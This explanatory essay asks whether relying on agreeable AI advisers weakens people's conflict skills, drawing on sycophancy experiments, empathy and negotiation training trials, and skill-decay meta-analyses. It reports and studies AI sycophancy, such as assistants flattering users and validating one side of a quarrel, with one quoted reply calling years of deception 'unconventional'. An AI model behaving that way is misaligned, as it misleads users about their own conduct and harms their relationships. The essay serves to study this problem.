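# Does relying on agreeable AI advisers weaken people's ability to handle conflict?

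## The claim and the skills it concerns

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their private lives as well as their work, and some of their questions are about quarrels. Suppose a man cancels dinner with a friend for the third time in a month, and she writes back that she is tired of being the one who waits. Hurt, he tells an assistant his side of the story and asks whether he did anything wrong. The assistant says that he was right to look after himself and that her message put unfair pressure on him. He feels better and does not call her.

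One exchange of this kind may change nothing beyond that week. But some psychologists and computer scientists worry that a person who deals with quarrels this way hundreds of times over several years might become worse at handling conflict. No known study has measured this directly, so both the worry and the replies to it are inferred from evidence on related questions.

### Three skills and one kind of adviser

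The worry concerns three abilities, called conflict skills here. Perspective-taking means working out what another person in a conflict thinks, feels and wants. In the example, this includes seeing that the friend minds the pattern more than the one dinner. Tolerating criticism means hearing it without withdrawing, attacking the critic or dismissing the criticism, and using what is valid in it. Repair means restoring a relationship after a conflict through actions such as apologising, making amends or changing one's behaviour. People can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. The man might see exactly why his friend is angry but not know how to apologise, and a test of perspective-taking alone would not detect that.

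An agreeable adviser is an AI assistant that tends to affirm the user's actions and views when asked for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define sycophancy as the tendency of large language models, the programs behind these assistants, to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. The form that matters in a quarrel is social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Unlike agreement with a false factual claim, it can't be identified by looking up the right answer, so researchers judge excess against a human benchmark, such as readers' verdicts on the same story.

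Such affirmation can be hard to notice. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's quoted reply didn't say whether it was wrong. It called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a flattering motive, "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

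The tendency comes from the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. People rate validation highly, as United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* explains, so the model learns to validate. The man in the example would probably have rated the reply he received highly that evening, before anyone knew whether the friendship would survive. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, calls this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". It adds that training is only one cause of the long-term risks it describes.

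### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that agreeable advisers weaken conflict skills joins five smaller claims:

1. People bring their conflicts to AI assistants.
2. The assistants affirm them.
3. People then have fewer conversations with each other about the conflict, or different ones. The man does not ring his friend, or he rings her convinced that she owes him the apology.
4. They get less practice, and less corrective feedback, meaning information about where they went wrong.
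5. Their ability declines, and it stays lower when the AI is absent.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power).

No single kind of study can test the whole claim. Records of real conversations can show how often people bring quarrels to AI and how often the replies affirm them. An experiment with one conversation can show how affirmation affects a person's judgement that day. Researchers who follow users for weeks or months can see whether those users talk to other people less. Whether losing practice reduces ability is an older question, and psychologists have studied it without AI by training people in social skills and by testing how much of a skill remains after a period without use.

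Much depends on whether AI conversations replace conversations with people or add to them. Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology expert, told TIME that conversations people used to have with neighbours, or in clubs and faith communities, are "being rerouted into chatbots". If the man consults the assistant at midnight but still rings his friend in the morning, he has lost no practice, though it is unclear how well he will listen to her after a night of hearing that he was right.

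### Ability, willingness and age

Skill erosion is a lasting loss of ability, meaning what a person can do when trying. A person can become less willing to do something without losing the ability to do it. For example, the man may not want to apologise after reading the assistant's reply. If a mutual friend then tells him how hurt she is and he writes a good apology, he had not lost the skill.

The distinction between ability and willingness matters because the best-known experiments concern willingness. Cheng and her co-authors found that people who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model reported being less likely to apologise or make amends. They also write of a capacity for self-correction, which is broader than what they measured. To show a loss of ability, a researcher would have to ask people, without AI help, to do their best at a task such as inferring what the other party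 felt, and then score their answers. Unwillingness could eventually lead to inability, since people who don't apologise for years get no practice at it, but answers given minutes after a chat cannot confirm such a long-term effect.

The risk also depends on age. A 45-year-old who has repaired many friendships could lose that skill after a period of little or no use, which is called skill decay. Failure to acquire, which is chiefly a concern for the young, means never learning a skill for lack of practice. This could happen to a 14-year-old who takes every falling-out to an assistant. An article in the Oman Observer describes similar teenagers, who did not want to take such questions to parents or friends and used AI to second-guess their developing sense of how to treat other people.

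In *Against frictionless AI* (2026), Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, psychologists at Toronto and Yale, expect the risk to be greater for young people. They argue that people who already have the relevant skills can use AI as a supplement, while those still learning them risk missing the experiences that build them. The article argues from research on effort and loneliness and reports no new data on conflict.

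Researchers also need different tests to detect the loss of a skill and the failure to acquire it. If the man's ability decays, his score will fall between one test and the next. The girl's score could rise every year and still end up lower than it would have been, and only a comparison with similar teenagers who did not rely on AI would show the gap. Evidence that adults keep their social skills through long disuse would be a reason to worry less about the man, but it would not show whether the girl is failing to acquire hers.

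### Reading the comparisons

Most of the relevant studies compare people who used an agreeable AI with a second group that used a disapproving AI, a neutral AI, or no AI. The meaning of a result depends on what the second group received, which is called the comparison condition. If people who used a flattering assistant apologise less than people who used a critical one, the flattery may have made the first group less willing to apologise, or the criticism may have made the second group more willing.

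Researchers often express the size of a difference as Cohen's d: the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose 100 people who rely on an agreeable adviser average 56 points on a test of perspective-taking, 100 people who do not average 60, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then

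d = (60 − 56) / 20 = 0.2

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and a d of 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average non-user outscores about 58 per cent of users at a d of 0.2 and about 79 per cent at 0.8.

A study samples only some people, so its d is an estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. In the example, the interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one more than twice as large as the estimate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same averages, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29 and no longer includes zero.

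### Who holds the worry, and on what grounds

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began her research after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts. In Stanford University's account, she worries that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". She says AI makes it easy to avoid friction with others, and that this friction can be productive for a relationship. This is a concern about what may happen, separate from her experimental findings.

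Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes a mechanism. Her *Science* commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), argues that people develop accountability and perspective-taking through social friction, the discomfort of disagreement and reproach. In *Scientific American*'s *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says that friction feels bad but people learn from it, and that the more distorted the feedback they get, the less they know how to navigate the real social world. If she is right, the man loses a phone call and also learns a false lesson about what his friends will put up with.

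A related argument applies to tolerating criticism. Clinical psychologists use the term "safety behaviours" for what anxious people do to avoid a feared situation. These behaviours bring relief but keep the person from finding out that the situation was bearable. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* extends the idea to learners who use AI to avoid a human instructor's comments, and so never find out that criticism is manageable and remain afraid of it. A quarrel with a friend is a different setting, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily.

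Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, raise the "use it or lose it" possibility that relying on chatbots for help with social interactions could degrade the human ability to get along with others. They present it as one of four possible harms that call for empirical research, not as a finding.

The same possibility later appeared in firmer form. Denton and colleagues list "atrophy of interpersonal skills" in a table of long-term risks, and the only work they cite for it is Keeler and Murphy's call for research. In their text they write, more cautiously, that persistent offloading of interpersonal problem-solving "may weaken" the skills that relationships need, and there they cite three other works:

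- Yuan, Cheng and Duan (2024), in *Impact of media dependence*, surveyed 428 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, on a single occasion. Five items asked about such things as comfort with acquaintances, hiding one's feelings and loneliness. Users who depended more on the app reported worse social lives, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Lonely people may simply have been likelier to take up the app.
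- Joseph (2025), in *The algorithmic self*, is an opinion essay, mainly about identity and introspection, with no data of its own.
- Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Some described strained relationships offline. The researchers had searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so the posts cannot show how common such trouble is.

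None of the four works tested a conflict skill. The risk may be real all the same, but the citations do not establish it.

The evidence is thin partly because few people in the field have looked. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on a technology. They did not search psychology journals, where a test of conflict skills would be more likely to appear.

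### The case for AI as practice

The same technology could improve the way people handle conflict. The man could ask the assistant to play his friend, try an apology, see how it comes across and try again. Denton and colleagues list this kind of role-play as a benefit, along with suggested ways to resolve a dispute and new perspectives on a relationship. Malfacini (2025) weighs the benefits and risks in *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships*. The Google researchers cite that article for social advice and skill practice as benefits, and for a reduced tolerance of human friction as a risk.

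Rehearsing with an AI may help most when people are too frightened to attempt the real conversation. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) recommends companion apps to people with social anxiety, autism or communication difficulties as a safe place to practise conversation and regulate emotions. People also tend to disclose more to a computer than to a person because they fear judgement less. Someone who can admit to a machine that he cancelled on a friend out of laziness may be closer to admitting it to the friend. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* suggests that AI may build relational skills if people treat it as a tool, but may replace relationships if its comforts are too hard to get from other people.

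Even critics of easy AI accept this possibility. Zohar and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which moderate friction helps people and excessive friction overwhelms them. A calmer second opinion might bring an explosive quarrel down to a level at which two people can talk. Zohar and colleagues also say their argument doesn't condemn washing machines or spellcheckers, because those remove tedious friction, while AI removes useful friction too. A quarrel contains both kinds. Someone learns very little from rewriting a furious message six times at midnight, but may learn a good deal from hearing that he has cancelled plans three times.

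An AI assistant doesn't have to be agreeable. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. The worry about lost skills therefore applies much more to advisers that affirm too readily than to a practice partner that pushes back.

The hopeful case has the same gap as the fearful one, however. Denton and colleagues report that rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI gives people greater confidence in the human conversation that follows. But an AI partner that praised every attempt could raise their confidence without changing their ability. To find out whether their ability has changed, someone has to watch them deal with another person and score what happens.

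## Training studies: how people learn to handle conflict, with and without AI

Avoiding quarrels can weaken people's ability to handle conflict only if quarrels, or something like them, build that ability. Psychologists know a good deal about how practice affects tasks with a clear right answer, such as typing or mental arithmetic. Their research on conflict includes studies of how children's quarrels change with age, and trials in which they taught adults to understand other people's feelings or to step back from an argument. Computer scientists have since added trials in which an AI plays the opponent or the coach.

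### The learning curve

Beginners follow explicit rules. The man who cancelled three dinners might start with a list: name what he did, leave out the excuse, and offer something specific to put it right. After enough practice, he can follow the steps fluidly without the list and pay some attention to how his friend is reacting. In 1967, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided this progress into a cognitive stage, an associative stage in which people gradually eliminate errors, and an autonomous stage in which they perform fluently.

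Improvement is fast at first and then slows. The power law of practice describes this for the time a task takes:

T = aN^(−b)

Here T is the time taken on attempt number N, a is the time taken on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the learner improves. If the first attempt takes 10 minutes and b is 0.3, the 10th takes about 5 minutes, the 100th about 2.5 and the 1,000th about 1.3. The first nine repetitions save five minutes, and the next 90 save only another two and a half. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1981 that the formula fits a wide range of tasks. Later researchers found that an exponential curve, which also flattens with practice, often fits a single learner better, and that averaging many learners together helps to produce the power law.

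The flattening matters for anyone who skips practice. Take two people with the values above, each of whom misses ten attempts. For someone with only 10 attempts behind them, those ten would have cut the time from 5.0 minutes to 4.1. For someone with 1,000 behind them, they would have saved about a fifth of a second. If conflict skills follow a similar curve, the 14-year-old who takes every falling-out to an assistant gives up far more per quarrel than the 45-year-old does. (The formula has no term for forgetting, so it can't show what happens to the older person's skill if he stops altogether.)

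They may not follow it closely. A typist sees a wrong letter at once, but a friend's reaction is a less reliable sign of whether an apology was good. She may accept a poor one because she is tired of arguing, or go quiet for a week for unrelated reasons. Speed also makes little sense as a measure of how well someone apologizes.

People also seem to be bad at judging their own attempts. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 US adults to comfort an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. When participants rated themselves after each conversation, 87 per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much". The figure was 9 per cent when an AI model scored the transcripts. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, so people weren't simply adding a few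 points to their true score. Someone who can't tell a good attempt from a bad one may practise for years and keep repeating the same mistake.

### Whether children learn from quarrelling

A 2001 meta-analysis by Brett Laursen, Betty Finkelstein and Nicole Betts pooled earlier studies of how young people settle disputes with their peers. *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships* describes Laursen's work as showing that coercion declines with age and that negotiation and disengagement have replaced it by late adolescence. Quarrels between adolescents and their parents change in much the same way. The trend is not entirely an improvement in conflict skills, because disengagement can mean walking away from a fair complaint as well as dropping a pointless argument.

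The change starts in early childhood. In *The influence of children's emotional comprehension on peer conflict resolution strategies*, average scores for positive strategies rose from 11.7 among three-year-olds to 15.3 among four-year-olds and 18.6 among five-year-olds. Scores for negative strategies rose from 15.4 at age three to 16.4 at age four, then fell to 13.8 at age five.

All of this evidence is correlational. Older children have had more quarrels, but they also have larger vocabularies, better memories and more schooling, and *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory* attributes the shift to cognitive development. A child who rarely quarrelled might improve nearly as fast. *Epidemiological research on parent–child conflict in the United States* states that ordinary conflict with parents "seems to foster" skills such as negotiating with authority, while conflict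 that families handle badly can escalate into hostility. If so, children learn much from a quarrel only when it goes reasonably well.

Researchers can't ethically keep a random half of a school class away from quarrels for five years, so they have instead taught pupils to handle conflict and measured the effect. The EPPI Centre's *Conflict resolution* summarises a review of school programmes that taught negotiation and peer mediation, in which pupils help other pupils to settle disputes. The programmes had positive effects overall, and some pupils kept the knowledge and skills after the teaching ended. Schools can therefore teach children to handle conflict, but the worry about AI depends on a separate question, whether children learn the same things from everyday quarrels.

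Asking for help is a normal part of learning to handle conflict. In *I take a deep breath first*, adolescents in Bogotá said they asked for forgiveness, set boundaries and waited for a good moment to talk. They also asked friends, parents or teachers to mediate or give advice. A teenager who takes a quarrel to an AI assistant is also asking for help, but the assistant usually has only that teenager's account. A teacher has often met the other child and may have heard her side.

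### Trials that taught the three skills

Perspective-taking has the strongest trial evidence, though most of it comes from studies of empathy, which includes sharing a feeling as well as recognising it. In *The Efficacy of Empathy Training*, Teding van Berkhout and Malouff (2016) pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants and found an overall effect of g = 0.63 (g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size). Trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so they estimated the missing results and lowered the figure to 0.51. With an effect of that size, the average trained person would outscore roughly 70 per cent of untrained people.

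Objective tests showed larger gains than questionnaires did, which is some evidence that trainees had not merely learned to describe themselves as empathic. But health professionals and university students gained more than other people, so the average may overstate how much the general public would gain.

The number of training hours made no detectable difference, which is surprising if empathy improves with practice. Short courses may teach a few useful rules early and add little after that, or the trials may differ in too many other ways to reveal an effect of hours. Paulus and Meinken (2022), in *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care*, found an effect of 0.58 across 13 studies with 1,315 participants, but they also could not trace it to any particular method or content.

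The longest follow-up in the studies Teding van Berkhout and Malouff pooled was six months, and later results conflict. Medical students in *The effect of Humanitude care methodology on improving empathy* lost their empathy gains after each of two courses, while staff in *Impact of a narrative medicine programme on healthcare providers' empathy scores* still had theirs 18 months later.

The nearest evidence on repair comes from couples. In *A brief intervention to promote conflict reappraisal*, Finkel and colleagues (2013) taught spouses to look at their own disagreements as a neutral outsider would. The exercise took 21 minutes in total, split into three writing sessions over a year. The researchers followed 120 couples for two years and randomly assigned half to do the exercise in the second year. Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second, it kept falling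 among couples who didn't do the exercise but stopped falling among those who did, apparently because their conflicts distressed them less.

That is a striking benefit from a 21-minute exercise, and few studies have tracked such a benefit for a year in real relationships. But the study didn't measure skills such as apologising, so spouses may have become calmer without getting any better at them. The couples were also doing fairly well to begin with. *Love Together, Parent Together (L2P2)*, a plan to adapt the exercise for parents of young children, describes the original sample as relatively low-risk. Stanford SPARQ, a university centre that publicises the exercise, says it works best in relationships that aren't already in serious trouble.

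Finkel's exercise is still a useful comparison with an agreeable adviser, because both give a person in a quarrel a third party's view of it. In the exercise, the third party is imaginary and takes neither side, and the spouse has to work out what that person would think.

Longer courses aim more directly at changing behaviour. Husbands and wives who attended the workshops in *Couple relationship education program "Living as Partners"* reported that they resolved conflicts more constructively and attacked or withdrew less. The result is relevant to tolerating criticism, but the spouses were describing their own behaviour immediately after the workshops, and Kumar's participants showed how much such self-reports can differ from performance.

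Trials that focus directly on tolerating criticism are much harder to find. One that comes close is Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, in which 25 students in a graduate psychotherapy course practised on AI patients over five weeks. After each session, the system picked one of four review activities at random. The activities differed in whether they included an AI's criticism of the student's replies, and in whether the student reflected on single replies or on the whole session.

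When students saw their reply beside the AI's criticism and suggested alternative, they revised 15 of 17 replies, compared with 5 of 10 without the criticism. Ten of the 15 revisions blended the student's wording with the AI's, and five copied the AI's. Blending looks a lot like using what is valid in a criticism and leaving the rest. But the students had chosen to do this reply-by-reply reflection, and they completed it after only 16 of the 88 sessions that offered it. The criticism was also private, came from a machine and concerned their technique, which made it an easier test than hearing from a hurt friend that they are unreliable.

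### An AI opponent that doesn't give in

In the same years, other researchers began to use AI to teach conflict skills directly. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system built on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The system draws on a theory that sorts what people say in disputes into talk of interests (what each side needs), appeals to rights (rules or standards of fairness) and uses of power (threats). According to the theory, threats and appeals to rights tend to provoke more of the same, while talk of interests gives both sides a way out of the dispute.

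The team's first problem was that the model was too agreeable. When they told it only to play the other side of a dispute, it began offering solutions before the learner had proposed anything, so any tactic could have won. They therefore had the system choose the opponent's next tactic and estimate how close the dispute was to a resolution before writing the opponent's line. The simulated opponent then held out until the learner had made several cooperative moves. After each message, the learner could look at other ways of putting it, see how the opponent might have reacted, and try again.

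To test the system, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 40 people online. All of them watched a four-minute video on the theory and could study a list of tactics. Half also practised with Rehearsal on three disputes. Then everyone argued by text with a researcher who did not know which training they had received, over a dispute that none of them had seen, with no AI to help. The two groups' messages differed considerably:

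| Average uses per conversation | Video and list only | With Rehearsal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and other power moves | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rights or rules | 0.5 | about 0 |

The groups did not differ reliably on a written quiz about the tactics. Practice had helped people use the tactics rather than name them, as the account of skill learning would predict.

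This evidence is unusually good because participants faced a person without assistance, but it has two weaknesses. The researcher followed the theory that Rehearsal teaches, retaliating against threats and softening when the participant cooperated, so the test rewarded what the training had rewarded. An angry friend may not soften so predictably. The conversation also took place right after the training, and Shaikh and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts.

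Two people who had practised with Rehearsal made only one interest-based move in the final argument, despite doing well on the quiz. One said they were stubborn by nature and did not want the other person to get their way once that person had been rude. This was unwillingness, which more practice would not necessarily change.

### Practice without correction

Rehearsal gave people both an opponent and feedback, so its trial could not show which of them helped. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested practice with and without feedback in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* They recruited 94 people with some background in psychology, social work or a similar field and less than a year's counselling experience. Each person counselled one AI patient for 10 minutes, practised on another for 20 minutes and counselled a third for 10. During the practice, a randomly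 chosen half received AI feedback on their replies, with an explanation and a better alternative where a reply fell short. Separate AI classifiers then measured the share of each person's replies in which they used a skill well.

Practice alone reduced the share of people's replies that showed strong empathy by 9.6 percentage points (d = −0.52). Among those who also received feedback, the share rose by 5.4 points, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was large (d = 0.72). The feedback group also asked better questions and reflected the patient's words back more skilfully than before, but its gains on those two skills were not reliably greater than those of the group that practised without feedback. The main evidence for feedback is therefore its effect on empathy.

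Among the people who practised alone, confidence in their own listening and questioning skills also rose, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Denton and colleagues counted greater confidence among the benefits of rehearsing a hard conversation with AI, but in this group it rose while empathy fell.

Louie, Shah and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because counsellors learned from the simulated patients' reactions. The patients doubted any advice they were given, and both groups, with and without feedback, cut back on unsuitable advice by about the same amount. But the patients reacted in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so the counsellors who had no other feedback gradually stopped trying to be warm. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it needs its own test. If it is right, a simulated partner can train people badly without anyone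 intending it.

Kumar and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Their participants held three four-minute conversations on a platform called Lend an Ear. Only 2.9 per cent of those who received no instruction between conversations improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6 per cent of those whom an AI coach advised after each conversation. On average, the coach raised expressed empathy by 0.98 standard deviations. Two videos of a human instructor, lasting about a minute and a half in total, raised it by 0.55, more than half as much as the coach. The coach and videos together raised it by 1.26.

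The headline figure of 0.98 needs some care because the same AI model coached participants and scored them, using the same principles for both. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. Raters mostly agreed with the AI when its scores for the two were far apart, but the coach's average effect was only 2.9 points, on a scale where participants' first scores ranged from −11 to 12. They equate this effect with an independent observer preferring the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices implies a figure closer to 58 per cent.

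AI feedback did not make a clear difference in every trial. *FaciliTrain* (2026) describes a voice-based system in which people practise leading a discussion among several simulated participants. In a controlled pilot, those who practised by themselves learned the techniques about as well as those who received AI feedback. A pilot can easily miss a moderate difference. Feedback may also matter less for this skill, perhaps because a leader can hear a group discussion going wrong, whereas someone who replies coldly to a patient may see no obvious sign of the mistake.

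Learners' opinions are a poor guide to which kind of feedback works. Students in the psychotherapy course rated AI criticism with reply-by-reply reflection as the most useful activity, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the whole session without AI. But in the practice session after that activity, the share of their replies containing strong questions fell by about 13 percentage points. Louie, Converse and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out techniques that the scoring did not cover. The drop could also plausibly be due to chance, since there were only 25 students and the estimated range for the drop only just excludes zero.

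### From simulated partners to real ones

The counselling trials and Lend an Ear tested people on AI partners that had no grievance against them. Comforting a stranger who has lost a job is easier in one important respect than listening to a friend who blames you. Kumar and colleagues expect the underlying skill to carry over to close relationships, where shared history and power change what a good reply is, but they acknowledge that they did not examine this.

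In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave 18 couples a chat application to use in staged and real conflicts. When someone writes an insult or a threat, the application briefly holds the message back and suggests a revision. On request, it also helps the user work out what each partner feels and needs. The researchers compared three versions, from a basic reminder to a warm, detailed guide. The warm guide changed both what people wrote and how they thought about the dispute in staged conflicts, but a plainer, neutral version worked better in real ones because angry people had less attention for a long explanation.

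That difference is a reason for caution about every result from a calm simulation, because someone who manages a technique in rehearsal may not manage it in the middle of a fight. But SpeakSoftly does not show that the couples acquired a skill, since the help stayed on the screen throughout. A couple could argue more gently with it for a year and still go back to insults after uninstalling it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing earlier work suggesting that heavy reliance on an outside agent could reduce people's ability to settle conflicts themselves.

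The AI trials provide very little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. Rehearsal, Lend an Ear and the 2025 counselling study each tested people in the same session as their training. The psychotherapy course ran for five weeks, but it measured skill in the next practice session, again with an AI patient. None of them checked how people handled a quarrel with a friend, partner or colleague weeks later, without assistance. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a survey in which 18 per cent of US teenagers had already used AI companions to practise social interaction, but he says the evidence that such use benefits the rest of their lives is tentative.

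### What an agreeable adviser leaves out

Among the systems that improved people's performance, the more successful ones offered some combination of an opposing view, correction and a chance to try again. These systems have little in common with an assistant that is told one side of a quarrel and approves of it.

| What the person uses | Opposing voice | Correction | Another attempt | Who the person was tested on |
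|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | An opponent who holds out | After each message | Yes | A researcher playing a role |
| Counselling practice alone | A patient who doubts advice | None | Yes | An AI patient |
| Counselling practice with feedback | A patient who doubts advice | During practice | Yes | An AI patient |
| Lend an Ear with AI coach | None; the partner wants comfort | After each conversation | Yes | An AI partner |
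| SpeakSoftly | The user's real partner | Before the message goes out | Yes, by rewording | The partner, with AI help |
| Agreeable adviser | None | Little or none | No | No one |

Correction has the best support of the three, because two randomised trials compared people who received it with people who did not. Repeated attempts do not seem to be enough on their own. Kumar's uncoached participants made three attempts and did not improve, and the counsellors who practised alone got worse at what mattered most to their patients.

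It is less certain whether practising with an opponent who pushes back helps people learn. The counsellors gave unsuitable advice less often after meeting patients who resisted it, even when no coach pointed out the problem. But that study had no group that skipped practice, so some of the change could have come from growing used to the task. Shaikh and colleagues showed that an ordinary model made an unrealistic opponent, based on two evaluators' rankings of its replies. They did not train anyone with this compliant model to see whether those learners did worse against a real person. Researchers should test this, because a user who asks an agreeable assistant to play an angry friend gets roughly the same kind of opponent.

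An agreeable adviser can leave out all three. When the man describes his cancelled dinners and hears that he was right, he gets some practice at telling his own side of the story, but he doesn't hear his friend's side, find out what he missed, or rehearse what he might say to her.

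## Retention studies: how fast unused skills fade

The 45-year-old who starts taking his quarrels to an agreeable adviser risks skill decay. Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, mostly in typists, soldiers, medical staff and laboratory volunteers, and very rarely in people trying to make up with a friend. Their results still give a rough idea of how much skill he could lose and how quickly.

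### The rate of loss

In most retention studies, researchers train people on a task, leave them without practice for days or months, and test them again. They express the change in standard deviations, like Cohen's d, and a negative figure means people got worse.

The best-known synthesis, published by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, combined 189 data points from 53 articles. People retested within a day of training had lost almost nothing (d = −0.01). Those retested after more than a year without use had lost about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a newly trained group to roughly the bottom 8 per cent.

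The estimate of skill loss after more than a year is shaky. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gives it as 1.40 in one place and 1.27 in another, and it is based on three data points covering 275 people in total. The losses also did not rise steadily with time, averaging 1.52 standard deviations after one to two weeks, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months.

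Skills appear to fade within a fortnight and recover by the second month, probably because studies with different gaps used different tasks, some of them as artificial as memorising nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement, the average loss of accuracy within a week shrank from 1.01 to 0.13.

In a later and much larger synthesis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimated how much skill people lose with each month of disuse. The table combines their estimates with the training gains and early losses in Tatel's dissertation, all in standard deviations.

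| What the test measured | Gain from training | Loss at the start | Further loss per month | Half the gain gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | about 6.5 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | about 13 months |
| A mixture of both | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | about 11 months |

For accuracy, the fitted line is

loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without use

After 6.5 months this gives 0.77, or about half of the 1.49 that people had gained. After a year it gives about 1.2.

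These averages cover skills as different as golf putting, balancing and inserting a breathing tube, and the results varied widely around them. The length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in the accuracy results. In Tatel's data, nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year, so the monthly rate is best supported over short periods, which are the least relevant to concerns about years of AI use.

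### What slows the loss

One protection is overlearning, or continuing to practise after becoming competent. An earlier meta-analysis that Tatel cites found that overlearning improved later retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur's team found little sign of a benefit, but 87 per cent of the studies they analysed lacked the information needed to check. If overlearning does help, the 45-year-old is probably better protected than many participants in retention studies, because he has had decades of arguments and reconciliations and they had a few hours of training.

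Occasional use helps too. In Tatel's analysis, people who had some opportunity to perform a skill during the gap lost accuracy more slowly than people who had none, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. The opportunity could be as small as an earlier test or some time on a simulator. It had no clear benefit for speed. Researchers had not assigned these opportunities at random across the studies, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of task involved.

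People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Early psychologists discovered this by experimenting on themselves. Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then needed only brief retraining. Another psychologist tested his own typing after 25 years without practice, and again after 50, when he was over 80.

In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in surgical stitching and barely practised since. The students had kept about 76 per cent of their gain in speed, 68 per cent of their reduction in errors and 60 per cent of their improvement in quality. When they repeated the task after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its level at the end of the course. Their quality scores also improved but remained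 below their end-of-course level.

Schildt and colleagues point out that the students had warmed up before the original tests but not before the test a year later. Some of the apparent decay may therefore have been due to the lack of a warm-up.

### Problems with the measurements

Fast relearning makes decay hard to measure. Someone who misses the first golf putt by two feet may sink most of the next nine, so an average of all ten would hide most of the loss. Tatel found that in 378 of 1,352 results, people performed better after a gap in practice than before it, and in 122 of these the gap was longer than a week. People rarely improve at a skill without practising it, so the tests had probably measured new learning, or participants had practised without telling anyone.

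Slowing down can also hide a loss of skill. A person who feels rusty may work more slowly and make no more mistakes than before, so a researcher who counted only mistakes would find no decline.

Ackerman and Tatel (2024), in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, tested 150 people a month after they had learned air traffic control and visual search tasks. They found that different ways of measuring and analysing performance led to biased conclusions about how much skill people had lost. Tatel thinks the published rates of skill loss are more likely to be too low than too high, mainly because of relearning.

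How much that first rusty attempt matters depends on the task. Tatel contrasts riding a bicycle, where a few wobbles do no harm, with resuscitating someone, where the first chest compressions may decide whether the person survives. An apology falls in between. If the man's first apology in three years comes out as a list of his friend's faults, she may hang up before he can try again. A researcher who averaged his scores over ten apologies would probably underestimate his problem.

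### Whether conflict skills fade in the same way

Tatel and Ackerman's rates do not cover conflict skills. Their analysis included only tasks with some movement other than speech, which ruled out anything people do entirely by talking. The figure of 0.08 a month therefore describes skills much more like stitching than like seeing a friend's point of view.

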